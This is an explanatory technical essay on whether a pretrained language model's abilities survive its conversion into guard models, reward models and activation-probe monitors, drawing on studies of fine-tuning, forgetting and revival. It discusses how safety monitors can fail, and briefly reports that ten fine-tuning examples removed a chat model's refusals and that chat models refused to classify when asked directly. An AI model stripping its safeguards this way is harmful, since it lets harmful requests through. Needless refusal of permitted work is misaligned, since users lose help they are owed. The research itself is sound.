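# Whether a pretrained model's wider abilities survive when it is turned into a narrow classifier

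## How a language model is turned into a classifier

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. With enough training text, it can write essays and code, recall facts and work through problems. Developers also use these networks for the much narrower task of taking in a text and returning a label or a number. A guard model labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A reward model gives a response a single score, which developers use to train other models. A probe is a small classifier that takes its input from inside another model. Any classifier used to watch another model's inputs, outputs or internal workings is a monitor.

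Most of these classifiers start as a language model (the base model) that can already do far more than sort texts. The base model is then turned into a classifier (the conversion). Whether its wider abilities remain afterwards matters because people tend to treat a classifier as a simple instrument, like a smoke detector. A classifier that retains the base model's knowledge of chemistry may catch things its training labels never covered, but if it also retains some of the base model's tendencies, it may make kinds of errors nobody tested for.

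### From text to hidden states to words

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds the result to that token's numbers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its list of numbers after that layer.

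In an ordinary language model, the last layer, called the head, is a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final hidden state by this table gives one number per token, and a formula called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

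The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its word head therefore has 4,096 × 128,000 weights, about 524 million, or 6.5% of the model. The other 7.5 billion or so produce the hidden states. These proportions are fairly typical for a model of this size. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) lists 36 layers and hidden states of the same size for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model.

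### A probe on an unchanged model

The lightest conversion leaves the base model alone and adds a formula beside it. Take a hidden state h from some layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ (the sigmoid function) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the probability that the text belongs to the class of interest, say "harmful". Training uses examples with a label y, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss:

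loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

The loss for a harmful prompt is 0.105 when p = 0.9 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. Training changes only w and b.

A text has many tokens, so the probe needs a way to combine them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method at Google DeepMind, which takes the hidden states from a layer in the middle of the model, computes w·h for every token, averages the results, adds b, and acts if the total passes a threshold. One harmful line in a very long prompt may barely change the average, so they also built probes that keep only the highest-scoring token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of combining tokens, using layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Because the monitored model already computes those hidden states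 while it answers the user, McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the compute of running a separate language model as the monitor.

A probe leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the model loses no abilities and writes for its users exactly as before. However, the probe can use only what the model has computed by the layer where the probe is attached. If that is layer 31, nothing the remaining 49 layers compute about a prompt affects how the probe classifies it.

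Probes also vary a lot in size. A linear probe on a 4,096-number hidden state has 4,097 trainable numbers. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which detect harmful content from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, have 12.6 million. That is under 0.2% of the base model's size, but about 3,000 times the linear probe's. A bigger probe generally has more capacity to compute the answer itself rather than extract one already present in the hidden state.

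### A new head on the old layers

The standard way to build a reward model is to replace the word head with a much smaller one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the prompt and response run through the model's layers and a single linear layer converts the last token's final hidden state into one number, the score. In a model with 8 billion weights and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this scalar head has about 4,000 weights.

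A guard model with a new head can train on the cross-entropy loss above, or on its version for several classes. Reward models need something else, because people find it hard to give a response an absolute mark and much easier to say which of two responses is better. The data therefore consist of pairs, one response chosen and one rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

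P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the annotator chose "Canberra" over "Sydney", and the reward model scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model's probability for the annotator's choice is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31, so training would push harder to raise Canberra's score relative to Sydney's. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5 because, as Lambert points out, only differences between scores count. A single reward score therefore has no fixed meaning.

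The developer chooses whether to train the layers under the new head. Training only the head produces a linear probe on the last layer, while full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. For some of the classifiers they compared with their probes, McKenzie and colleagues removed the word head, attached a linear one and fine-tuned the whole model. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original weights, so recovering them requires a saved copy.

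Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper alternative from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Each layer of the model contains large tables of weights. LoRA freezes such a table, W₀, and adds the product of two thin ones, so that the layer computes with

W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536 trainable weights, about 0.4% of the number in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Hu and colleagues reduced the trainable share to 0.01% on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

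The two thin tables form an adapter that the developer can keep separate or merge into the frozen weights. Subtracting BA from the merged table gives back W₀, so anyone who has the adapter can recover the base model, but someone who receives only the merged weights can't do this. An adapter can change a model's behaviour a great deal despite having few trained weights. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better on the tasks they tried. We therefore can't tell from the number of trained weights whether the model still behaves like its base in other respects when the adapter is switched on.

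### A classifier that writes its verdict

A generative classifier keeps the word head and produces its label as text. Each training example is a text followed by its correct label, and the loss is the same next-token cross-entropy as in pretraining, applied to the words of the label. If the correct word is "unsafe" and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes guard models that Alibaba's Qwen team built in two of these ways from one family of base models. The team trained the generative version, starting from instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, on 1.19 million labelled samples to write "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with a category of harm. The streaming version has new classification heads on the last hidden state and scores a response token by token while another model is still writing it. Qwen reported that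 the generative version performed around two points better on average. This is weak evidence about which kind of head is better, since the streaming version also has to judge a response before seeing the end of it.

Some generative classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a label. The models in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* do this, using a policy that the user supplies. Other generative classifiers get no extra training. McKenzie and colleagues gave ordinary chat models a conversation with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each. They used this method because the models often refused to answer when asked directly, a habit from earlier training that interfered with classification.

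The conversions leave the original weights in different places, and it takes different amounts of work to get ordinary text out of the result.

| Conversion | Original weights afterwards | Getting text out again |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Untouched | Nothing to do; the model still writes |
| New head, full fine-tuning | Overwritten, apart from the discarded word head | Put the old word head back on the altered layers |
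| New head, LoRA | Frozen under a removable adapter | Put the old word head back, with the adapter on or off |
| Generative classifier | Untouched if only prompted, frozen under LoRA, overwritten by full fine-tuning | Prompt it with a different request |

With LoRA, switching the adapter off restores the base model, so a test of what the classifier itself can do has to leave the adapter on.

### Four things "survive" can mean

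The reward model in the earlier example, which scores answers about Australia, was built from a base model that had learned that the capital is Canberra. That knowledge might survive the conversion in four separate ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The knowledge may be decodable from the reward model's hidden states, meaning that a new probe trained on them picks out the right city. This is relatively easy to test, but the probe may be detecting something more superficial than the researcher intended. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four model families. Probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about as accurately when applied to two of its successors, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model, even though the direction in the hidden states that marks harmful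 requests had turned by up to 35 degrees. (Two directions 35 degrees apart still overlap by about 82%, so this is less surprising than it sounds.) On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so part of what carried over was closer to alarming vocabulary than to an understanding of harm.

Knowledge may also affect the verdict. The reward model scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" even though no pair in its preference data concerned Australia. Showing this requires an experiment on the score itself, such as changing the fact in the response while keeping length and style constant. This sense probably matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a classifier.

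A surviving ability may also be visible when the model is prompted to write. A researcher can ask a generative classifier for the capital of Australia. If the model has a scalar head, the researcher must first put the old word head back, and a failure is then hard to interpret. Training may have changed the final hidden states just enough that the old head no longer works with them, even though the knowledge is still intact a few layers earlier.

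Finally, the converted model may fail to produce the answer but recover the knowledge after brief retraining. How brief should be judged against a comparison, ideally with a similar model that never had the ability and has to learn it from scratch. If the converted model takes far less training, the recovery is a revival and the ability was latent, meaning that the weights still supported it although the outputs didn't show it.

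A classifier can have some of these without the others, in most combinations. Its hidden states might contain a fact that never affects a score. It might also score facts correctly but write gibberish when its word head is restored.

### A formal definition of a capability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, offer a precise definition that fits the first of these senses, decodability. They split each input x into a part that says which task to do and a part, x_d, that holds the data. A capability C comes with a function f_C that gives the correct output for the data, and with a set of inputs X_C to which it applies. A model M with L layers possesses the capability if

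for every x in X_C there is a layer l ≤ L such that Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Read_l is a linear probe at layer l. A simple formula must be able to recover the right answer from somewhere inside the model, whether or not the model ever outputs it. The definition is restricted to X_C because abilities have limits. The paper's example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly as long as the numbers fit in 8 bits and gives wrong but well-formed answers beyond that.

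If fine-tuning leaves a capability f_C in place and learns only a small transformation g on top of it, Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. The wrapper changes the model's behaviour, but they report that removing it brings the old capability back in small models trained on artificial tasks.

They describe the definition as idealised, and it does leave out a lot. It requires the right answer on every input, whereas real abilities come in degrees. It doesn't count information that the hidden states hold in a form no linear formula can extract. It covers a single answer read off at one point, which suits counting letters or naming a capital much better than writing a proof, where the model has to build on its own output over hundreds of tokens. It also doesn't require the answer to affect the model's final output, so a reward model could meet the definition for thousands of facts even if none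 of them influenced its scores.

### Abilities and goal-like behaviour

The definition also excludes preferences, because it needs a correct output to compare with. An ability is something a model can do when a task requires it, whereas goal-like behaviour is a consistent tendency to favour some outcome across situations, whatever the task. A model can explain fraud well without any tendency to commit it, so a probe that finds the concept of fraud in the hidden states has found at most an ability.

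In a classifier with a scalar head, goal-like behaviour can show only as a tilt in the scores. Even a mild tilt can come from the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and friendship, even when the preference data were identical. Such a leaning is far short of a plan or a goal in the stronger sense, which would have to shape verdicts across many unrelated inputs to bring about a particular outcome. A classifier could keep every fact its base model knew without having such a goal.

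## What the training objective changes and what it leaves alone

The labels that turn a language model into a classifier contain very little information compared with what the model's weights can store. Qwen trained its guard models on 1.19 million samples, and a three-way label holds at most 1.6 bits, so the safety labels contain at most about 1.9 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) estimates that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at least 16 billion bits for a model with 8 billion weights. A huge number of weight settings would therefore fit the labels equally well. Only some of them preserve the base model's other abilities, and whether training reaches one of those depends on how it changes the weights.

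### One example pushes in one direction

For each example, the training software computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

Take a classifier with a scalar head, p = σ(w·h + b), and the two-class cross-entropy loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score w·h + b is p − y. The score changes with h at the rate w, so

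gradient on h = (p − y)w.

Since p − y is a single number, every example pushes its final hidden state along the same line, the direction of w. The label affects only the sign and size of that push. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the 4,095 directions perpendicular to w get no push. For preference pairs, the loss likewise pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction.

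Suppose the last step before the head is a linear map, h = Bx. The gradient on B is (p − y)wxᵀ, a matrix whose (i, j) entry is (p − y)wᵢxⱼ. Every row is a multiple of x, so the matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change to B can have.

As a two-dimensional example, let B be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let x = (2, 1), w = (1, 0) and b = 0. The label is 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. Then h = Bx = (2, 1), the score w·h + b is 2, and p = σ(2) = 0.88. The gradient on B has rows (1.76, 0.88) and (0, 0). After one gradient step with the head held fixed, the first row of B is (0.824, −0.088) and the second is still (0, 1). The score falls to 1.56 and p to 0.83.

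Other parts of a model may need to read other things from h. Call such a readout v·h. For a new input x′, the step changes it by

−0.1 × (p − y) × (v·w) × (x·x′).

The readout therefore moves only if v overlaps with the head and the new input overlaps with the training input.

| Readout v | Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), same as the head | (2, 1) | 2 | 1.56 |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to the head | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
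| (1, 1), partly overlapping | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.56 |
| (1, 1), partly overlapping | (1, −2), perpendicular to x | −1 | −1 |

In a real model, v could be the word head's row for "Canberra". Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, so an unrelated readout would move less than 2% as much as the classifier's own score. This is the best argument that conversion does little harm.

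Real directions and inputs aren't random, though, and different texts tend to have overlapping hidden states. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow topics such as false facts about baking. Even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, the hidden states had shifted in a consistent direction that revealed the topic. Removing the shift made the models better on unrelated data, so the shift had been doing some damage. These models learned to write text rather than classify it, but the shift looks much like a large-scale version of the change to B.

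In a generative classifier, the gradient reaches h through the word head instead. It is the sum of (pₖ − yₖ)uₖ over the vocabulary, where uₖ is the word head's row for token k. Once the model puts nearly all its probability on "safe" and "unsafe", the gradient again lies almost entirely along one line, given by the difference between those two rows.

### Deeper layers and longer training

If w stayed fixed, the total change to B after any number of plain gradient steps would be a rank-one matrix. In practice, training also updates the head. Its gradient is (p − y)h, so w changes direction and later examples push B in new directions. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also rescales each weight's step separately, which breaks the exact rank-one form.

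The argument is weaker still for earlier layers. The gradient on the hidden state at an earlier layer is (p − y)Jᵀw, where J is a table of how the final hidden state responds to small changes at that layer. Because the layers in between are nonlinear, J differs from text to text, and the gradients from thousands of examples can point in thousands of different directions. A change in layer 5 also alters the input to every later layer. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning that stays close to the pretrained weights as approximately linear, which means the effects of separate steps roughly add up. The one-step analysis is therefore most reliable when training is short and changes the weights little.

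Very long training could in principle erase everything except the label. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports that image classifiers lose the variation within each class late in training, whereas language models keep it because it stores context. In a fully collapsed guard model, a bomb recipe and a threatening letter would have the same final hidden state, and no new head could tell them apart. Ordinary fine-tuning probably stops well before this point. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no collapse on four benchmarks within the standard number of epochs (passes through the training data). Two of the benchmarks used BERT, an older language model, to classify online comments and pairs of sentences.

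### The loss has no term for other abilities

So far the case is that the label gives training little reason to disturb other abilities. It also gives training no reason to keep them. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) writes down the objective a developer would ideally minimise:

loss on the new task + loss on general text.

Developers usually minimise only the classification loss, often because they lack the original pretraining data. A weight change that slightly improves classification but ruins the model's ability to use French therefore still lowers the loss.

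Fine-tuning can do more damage to a model's earlier abilities when it moves the weights further. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved that when a chat model with earlier safety training is fine-tuned, the loss on its old behaviour rises by at most L × ε, where ε is the largest distance the weights may move and L measures how steeply that loss can change near the original weights. The proof doesn't rely on anything specific to safety, so it should apply to any earlier ability. The actual increase may be smaller than this bound, and nobody knows L with much precision for a large model.

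Direct evidence of damage in a classifier comes from an older model, RoBERTa. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) trained it to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. After three epochs, its average confidence was nearly 100% even on Wikipedia passages, for which the task makes no sense. The hidden states of texts from different domains had also become hard to tell apart, at least in a two-dimensional plot. Adding the original word-prediction loss to the classification loss gave the best-calibrated confidence of the methods they compared.

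Marek and colleagues get a similar benefit without stored data. They let the base model generate text and penalise the fine-tuned model for predicting that text differently, which nearly eliminated forgetting in their experiments. Some reward models keep the word-prediction head and a text loss for much the same reason. A classifier trained only on labels has no loss term that protects against forgetting.

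### A random head distorts good features

A new head usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses why this matters in a network made of a pretrained linear map B and a linear head. As in the worked example, the gradient changes B only along directions present in the training inputs, so hidden states for inputs in perpendicular directions stay the same. The head then adapts to the changed hidden states and produces errors on the unchanged ones.

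With a random head, the early pushes are large and go in an arbitrary direction. Kumar and colleagues proved that full fine-tuning from such a head makes errors on unfamiliar inputs at every moment of training, even with perfect pretrained features and infinitesimally small steps, so stopping early does not solve the problem. They propose training the head first, with the layers frozen, and then training everything. By the time the layers are unfrozen, p − y is small for most examples. A harmless text with p = 0.05 pushes about 18 times less hard than one with p = 0.88.

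They tested this on image classifiers. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on familiar kinds of image and 59.3% on unfamiliar kinds, while training the head alone averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Training the head first and then the whole network did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset it also moved the hidden states about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. The theory also predicted that hidden states for unfamiliar images would stay put, but on that dataset they moved 89% as far as those for familiar ones.

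Later work on language models examines the learning rate rather than the head. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each on assistant conversations and compared them at equal training loss. Higher learning rates left the models with less general ability and rotated the main directions of their hidden states further from the base model's. They attribute this to the size of individual steps. Doubling a step roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the fall in the loss, so large steps cause more rotation for the same fall in loss.

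In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower than another run on the new task, but 9.27 points higher on a suite of older abilities. Developers who tune only for the new task would pick the run that did worse on the older abilities. There may be no setting that is safe for every model and task, since *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the learning rate varies with both.

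### Outputs change fast and hidden states slowly

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, separated the loss of a behaviour from the loss of the knowledge behind it. They trained small models on an artificial grammar, deleted half of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on text that used only the remaining rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their writing. They could still interpret text that used those rules, and this ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

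Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to how steps accumulate. Under Adam, each step is roughly η, the learning rate. After t steps in the same direction, a weight has moved about ηt, while random steps partly cancel and move it only about η√t. Suppressing an output takes steps in a consistent direction, so the time required is proportional to 1/η. The hidden states decay through accumulated noise, which takes time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. The measured curves fit both rules. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero, made the hidden states decay sooner, and a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this.

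A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped writing French long before step 100, and its hidden states began to lose French after that. But all these models still predicted text, so applying the result to a classifier with a new head is an extrapolation.

### Rewards from hidden states and from token probabilities

Whatever survives in the hidden states can help a classifier only if the score depends on them in the right way. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways to score a response y to a prompt x. An explicit reward model is the standard kind with a scalar head. An implicit one computes

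β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the response, π_ref is the probability before training and β is a constant. Both can start from the same base model and use the same preference pairs and loss.

Suppose the hidden states are fixed. One training step on an explicit model changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected).

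If the base model gives "I agree" and "Absolutely" similar hidden states, training that raises the reward for one also raises the reward for the other. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the two responses share tokens. Where the tokens differ, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the others, so increasing the reward for "I agree" may reduce the reward for "Absolutely".

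Razin and colleagues tested this with four responses expressing agreement, four expressing disagreement, and paraphrases of each. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, where guessing would score 50%. Training updated all the weights, so the result doesn't depend on frozen hidden states. With ordinary chat data the gap was smaller, and implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

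The poor generalisation arises when a model scores a response by the probability of the response's own words. It does not show that text labels generalise badly, because Razin and colleagues also tested models that judge a response by the probability of the word "Yes", and these behaved like explicit reward models.

### Predictions to test

At equal accuracy, classifiers trained with a lower learning rate should keep more of the base model. Extra epochs should remove abilities from the outputs before removing them from the hidden states. In *CLSGen*, Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw a clinical classifier's writing collapse after about 11 epochs. If abilities do disappear from the outputs first, a probe might still have found much of the model's knowledge. Base models with little spare capacity should lose more, since Marek and colleagues found that small models with very long pretraining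 had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new.

The prediction for LoRA is less clear. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites studies in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning, but Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more in a model with 205 million weights. Xie and Alanwar (2026) may explain the difference in *The Intruder Threshold*. An adapter concentrates its update in a few directions, and above a certain strength, which they calculate for each layer, it creates a dominant new direction that drives forgetting. Full fine-tuning spreads its update out and stays below the threshold. If they are right, a weak adapter should preserve the base model well, and a strong one may do worse than full fine-tuning.

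Training a model to output its labels as text should distort the hidden states less at the start than adding a new classification head, because the layer that predicts words is already trained. It should also suppress ordinary writing more directly, since every example lowers the probability of all words except the label. The resulting classifier might therefore respond to any question with "safe" even though its hidden states still encode the answer.

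## Retraining experiments that try to bring lost abilities back

To test whether a classifier has lost an answer or only stopped giving it, researchers can retrain it briefly on ordinary questions and see how quickly the right answers return. But if the model names capitals correctly after a thousand examples, it may have learned them from those examples rather than recovered them.

### A counting task with a shortcut

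Experiments by Jain and colleagues contributed a lot to the idea that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities. They used small models so that they could know exactly what each one could do. They built some with Tracr, a software library that compiles a short program directly into a network's weights. They trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, each preceded by marker tokens that specified a task, such as counting a given letter.

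In the main experiment, a model learned to count letters, mostly a. Between 0.1% and 30% of its counting examples, depending on the run, were for b. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only b. In most runs, they made a shortcut possible by having b occur exactly once more than a in some or all of the new strings. For example, "abbab" has two a's and three b's, so a model can get the right answer by counting a as before and then adding 1, which is the wrapper. On "abbbb", which breaks the pattern, a model with this wrapper would answer 2 instead of 4.

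When b had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut was common, the models soon failed at counting a's. But linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the hidden states about as well as before fine-tuning, except when b had been rare and the learning rate was the higher of the two tested. At the lower rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the models' ability to count a's and made them worse at counting b's. Similarly, in the compiled models trained at the lower rate, attention (the step in which each token draws information from others) still went to the a's after training on b.

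Jain and colleagues then retrained the models to count a, which they call reverse fine-tuning. Models with plenty of practice on b in pretraining needed 100 to 1,000 steps, and models with little practice needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting b took 4,500 steps to learn to count a perfectly, and did so only at the higher learning rate. It therefore needed 1.5 to 45 times as many steps as the retrained models, and the difference was smallest for the models with the clearest signs of a wrapper. For those models, the pruning result is better evidence that the ability survived, because deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a network to count. However, Jain and colleagues did use data from the old task to choose which neurons to delete.

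They also tried a more realistic case, small models that write children's stories on request. They fine-tuned these to stop writing plot twists and then retrained them to write twists again. The comparison model had never seen a story with a twist in pretraining. Before retraining, one of the fine-tuned models and the comparison model each put twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the figures were 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the comparison model, and after 3,000 steps they were 75% and 81%. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, so the gap at 30 steps may amount to four stories. The fine-tuned models' training loss is more convincing evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

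### Facts that vanish within 150 steps

Much of what a language model learns consists of separate facts rather than a single skill like counting. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which required no new facts. In a second task, the model learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. During the first 150 of that task's 62,500 training steps, accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

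Zheng and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training. They retrained each copy for one pass through half of the first task's data, which covered 100,000 people, and tested it on the other half. This was a lot of retraining, but it didn't include the tested facts, and one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. A model that had lost the facts would therefore have scored close to zero. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the second task scored 96%.

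They call the effect spurious forgetting and argue that the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. The weight changes support this. The first 150 steps of training on the second task changed the weights along nearly the same set of directions as training on the first task had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid the first task's changes.

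Zheng and colleagues also found the effect in a real chat model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. Ten training examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the ability survived than the result with invented people, because ten examples might be enough to teach a habit as simple as refusing from scratch.

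### What hides a fact and what uncovers it

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out a mechanism for the sudden loss. They also used invented people, but divided the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two groups. The pretraining data covered people with answers from both groups, while the fine-tuning data covered new people whose answers all came from the second group. Recall of the first-group facts from pretraining collapsed, then partly recovered even though none of those facts reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly and permanently.

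The collapse follows from the way a gradient step spreads. As in the worked example with the matrix B, training on one input also moves the hidden states of inputs that overlap with it. Prompts such as "The hometown of … is" overlap heavily whatever name they contain. If α measures this overlap and δ is the gradient on the hidden state averaged over the new facts, each old hidden state h changes at approximately the rate

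dh/dt = −αδ.

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. When all the new answers come from one group of words, the individual gradients point in similar directions and δ is large, so all the old hidden states move together towards that group.

Suppose the model originally scored the possible answers for someone's hometown as Boston 5, Denver 3 and Lima 1. If the shift adds 6 to every city in Lima's group, Lima now scores 7 and the model gives the wrong answer. Boston still leads Denver by 2, and subtracting the 6 makes Boston the top answer again. In a trained model, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the old facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline.

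The partial recovery depends on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a growing shared shift shrinks the part of the hidden state that distinguishes one person from another. This helps early in training, because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift weakens those too, so training reverses it and the old facts return. The slow decline, which is the only part of the forgetting that lasts, comes from changes specific to each fact that keep accumulating.

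Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with a billion weights, on real facts that it knew. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned attributes, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers, its recall never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, which keeps the shared shift useful. In both cases, they restored most of the old facts by subtracting the largest single component from the change in each weight matrix, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

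This is probably the most relevant result for a guard model that writes its labels. Such a model chooses its answers from only two or three words, so they are about as concentrated as answers can be, and the text it classifies gives strong clues to the label. If the mechanism carries over, other answers should disappear from the model's outputs early and stay hidden while the classification training continues, even though most of the facts behind them are intact. Palit and colleagues didn't test a classifier, and they warn that the recovery driven by normalisation is likely to be weaker on real data.

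### Word prediction after preference training

Retraining doesn't restore every lost ability. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models made from them by training on human preferences. The chat models were consistently worse at predicting the next token on nine collections of text, ranging from Wikipedia to chat logs. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, but the chat models still predicted less well, even on the chat logs.

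The chat models were overconfident, and they were also worse at ranking possible words. In a test on the last words of narrative passages, before any retraining, the base model with 7 billion weights ranked an average of 7.6 wrong words above the right one, and its chat version ranked 10.0. For the versions with 70 billion weights, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6.

This counts against the view that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper. But the test was much stricter than Zheng and colleagues'. The base models got the same extra training, so the chat models had to catch up with models that were also changing, and they had to match a whole probability distribution rather than produce one correct answer. A chat model could retain all of its base model's factual knowledge and still score worse on this measure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't settle whether the lost predictions are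 still in the weights.

They suggest that a model needs a fairly predictable plan to write a long, coherent answer, and that preference training therefore concentrates probability on a few continuations. A classifier doesn't write long answers, so it doesn't need such a plan. But training on one-word labels narrows the output even further, so it would be surprising if ordinary word prediction were unharmed.

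### How much retraining counts as revival

Zheng and colleagues' split works because the facts about their invented people are independent. It doesn't work for a skill such as algebra, because practice on half of the problems teaches methods that solve the other half. For a skill, the natural control is a model that never learned it, like the storytelling model that never saw a twist. This is practical for small models, but pretraining an 8-billion-weight model again without algebra would be extremely expensive.

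Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to limit how much the model can learn from retraining. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That seems too little to contain a complex skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the frozen weights. An auditor could apply the same restriction when retraining a classifier to look for hidden abilities.

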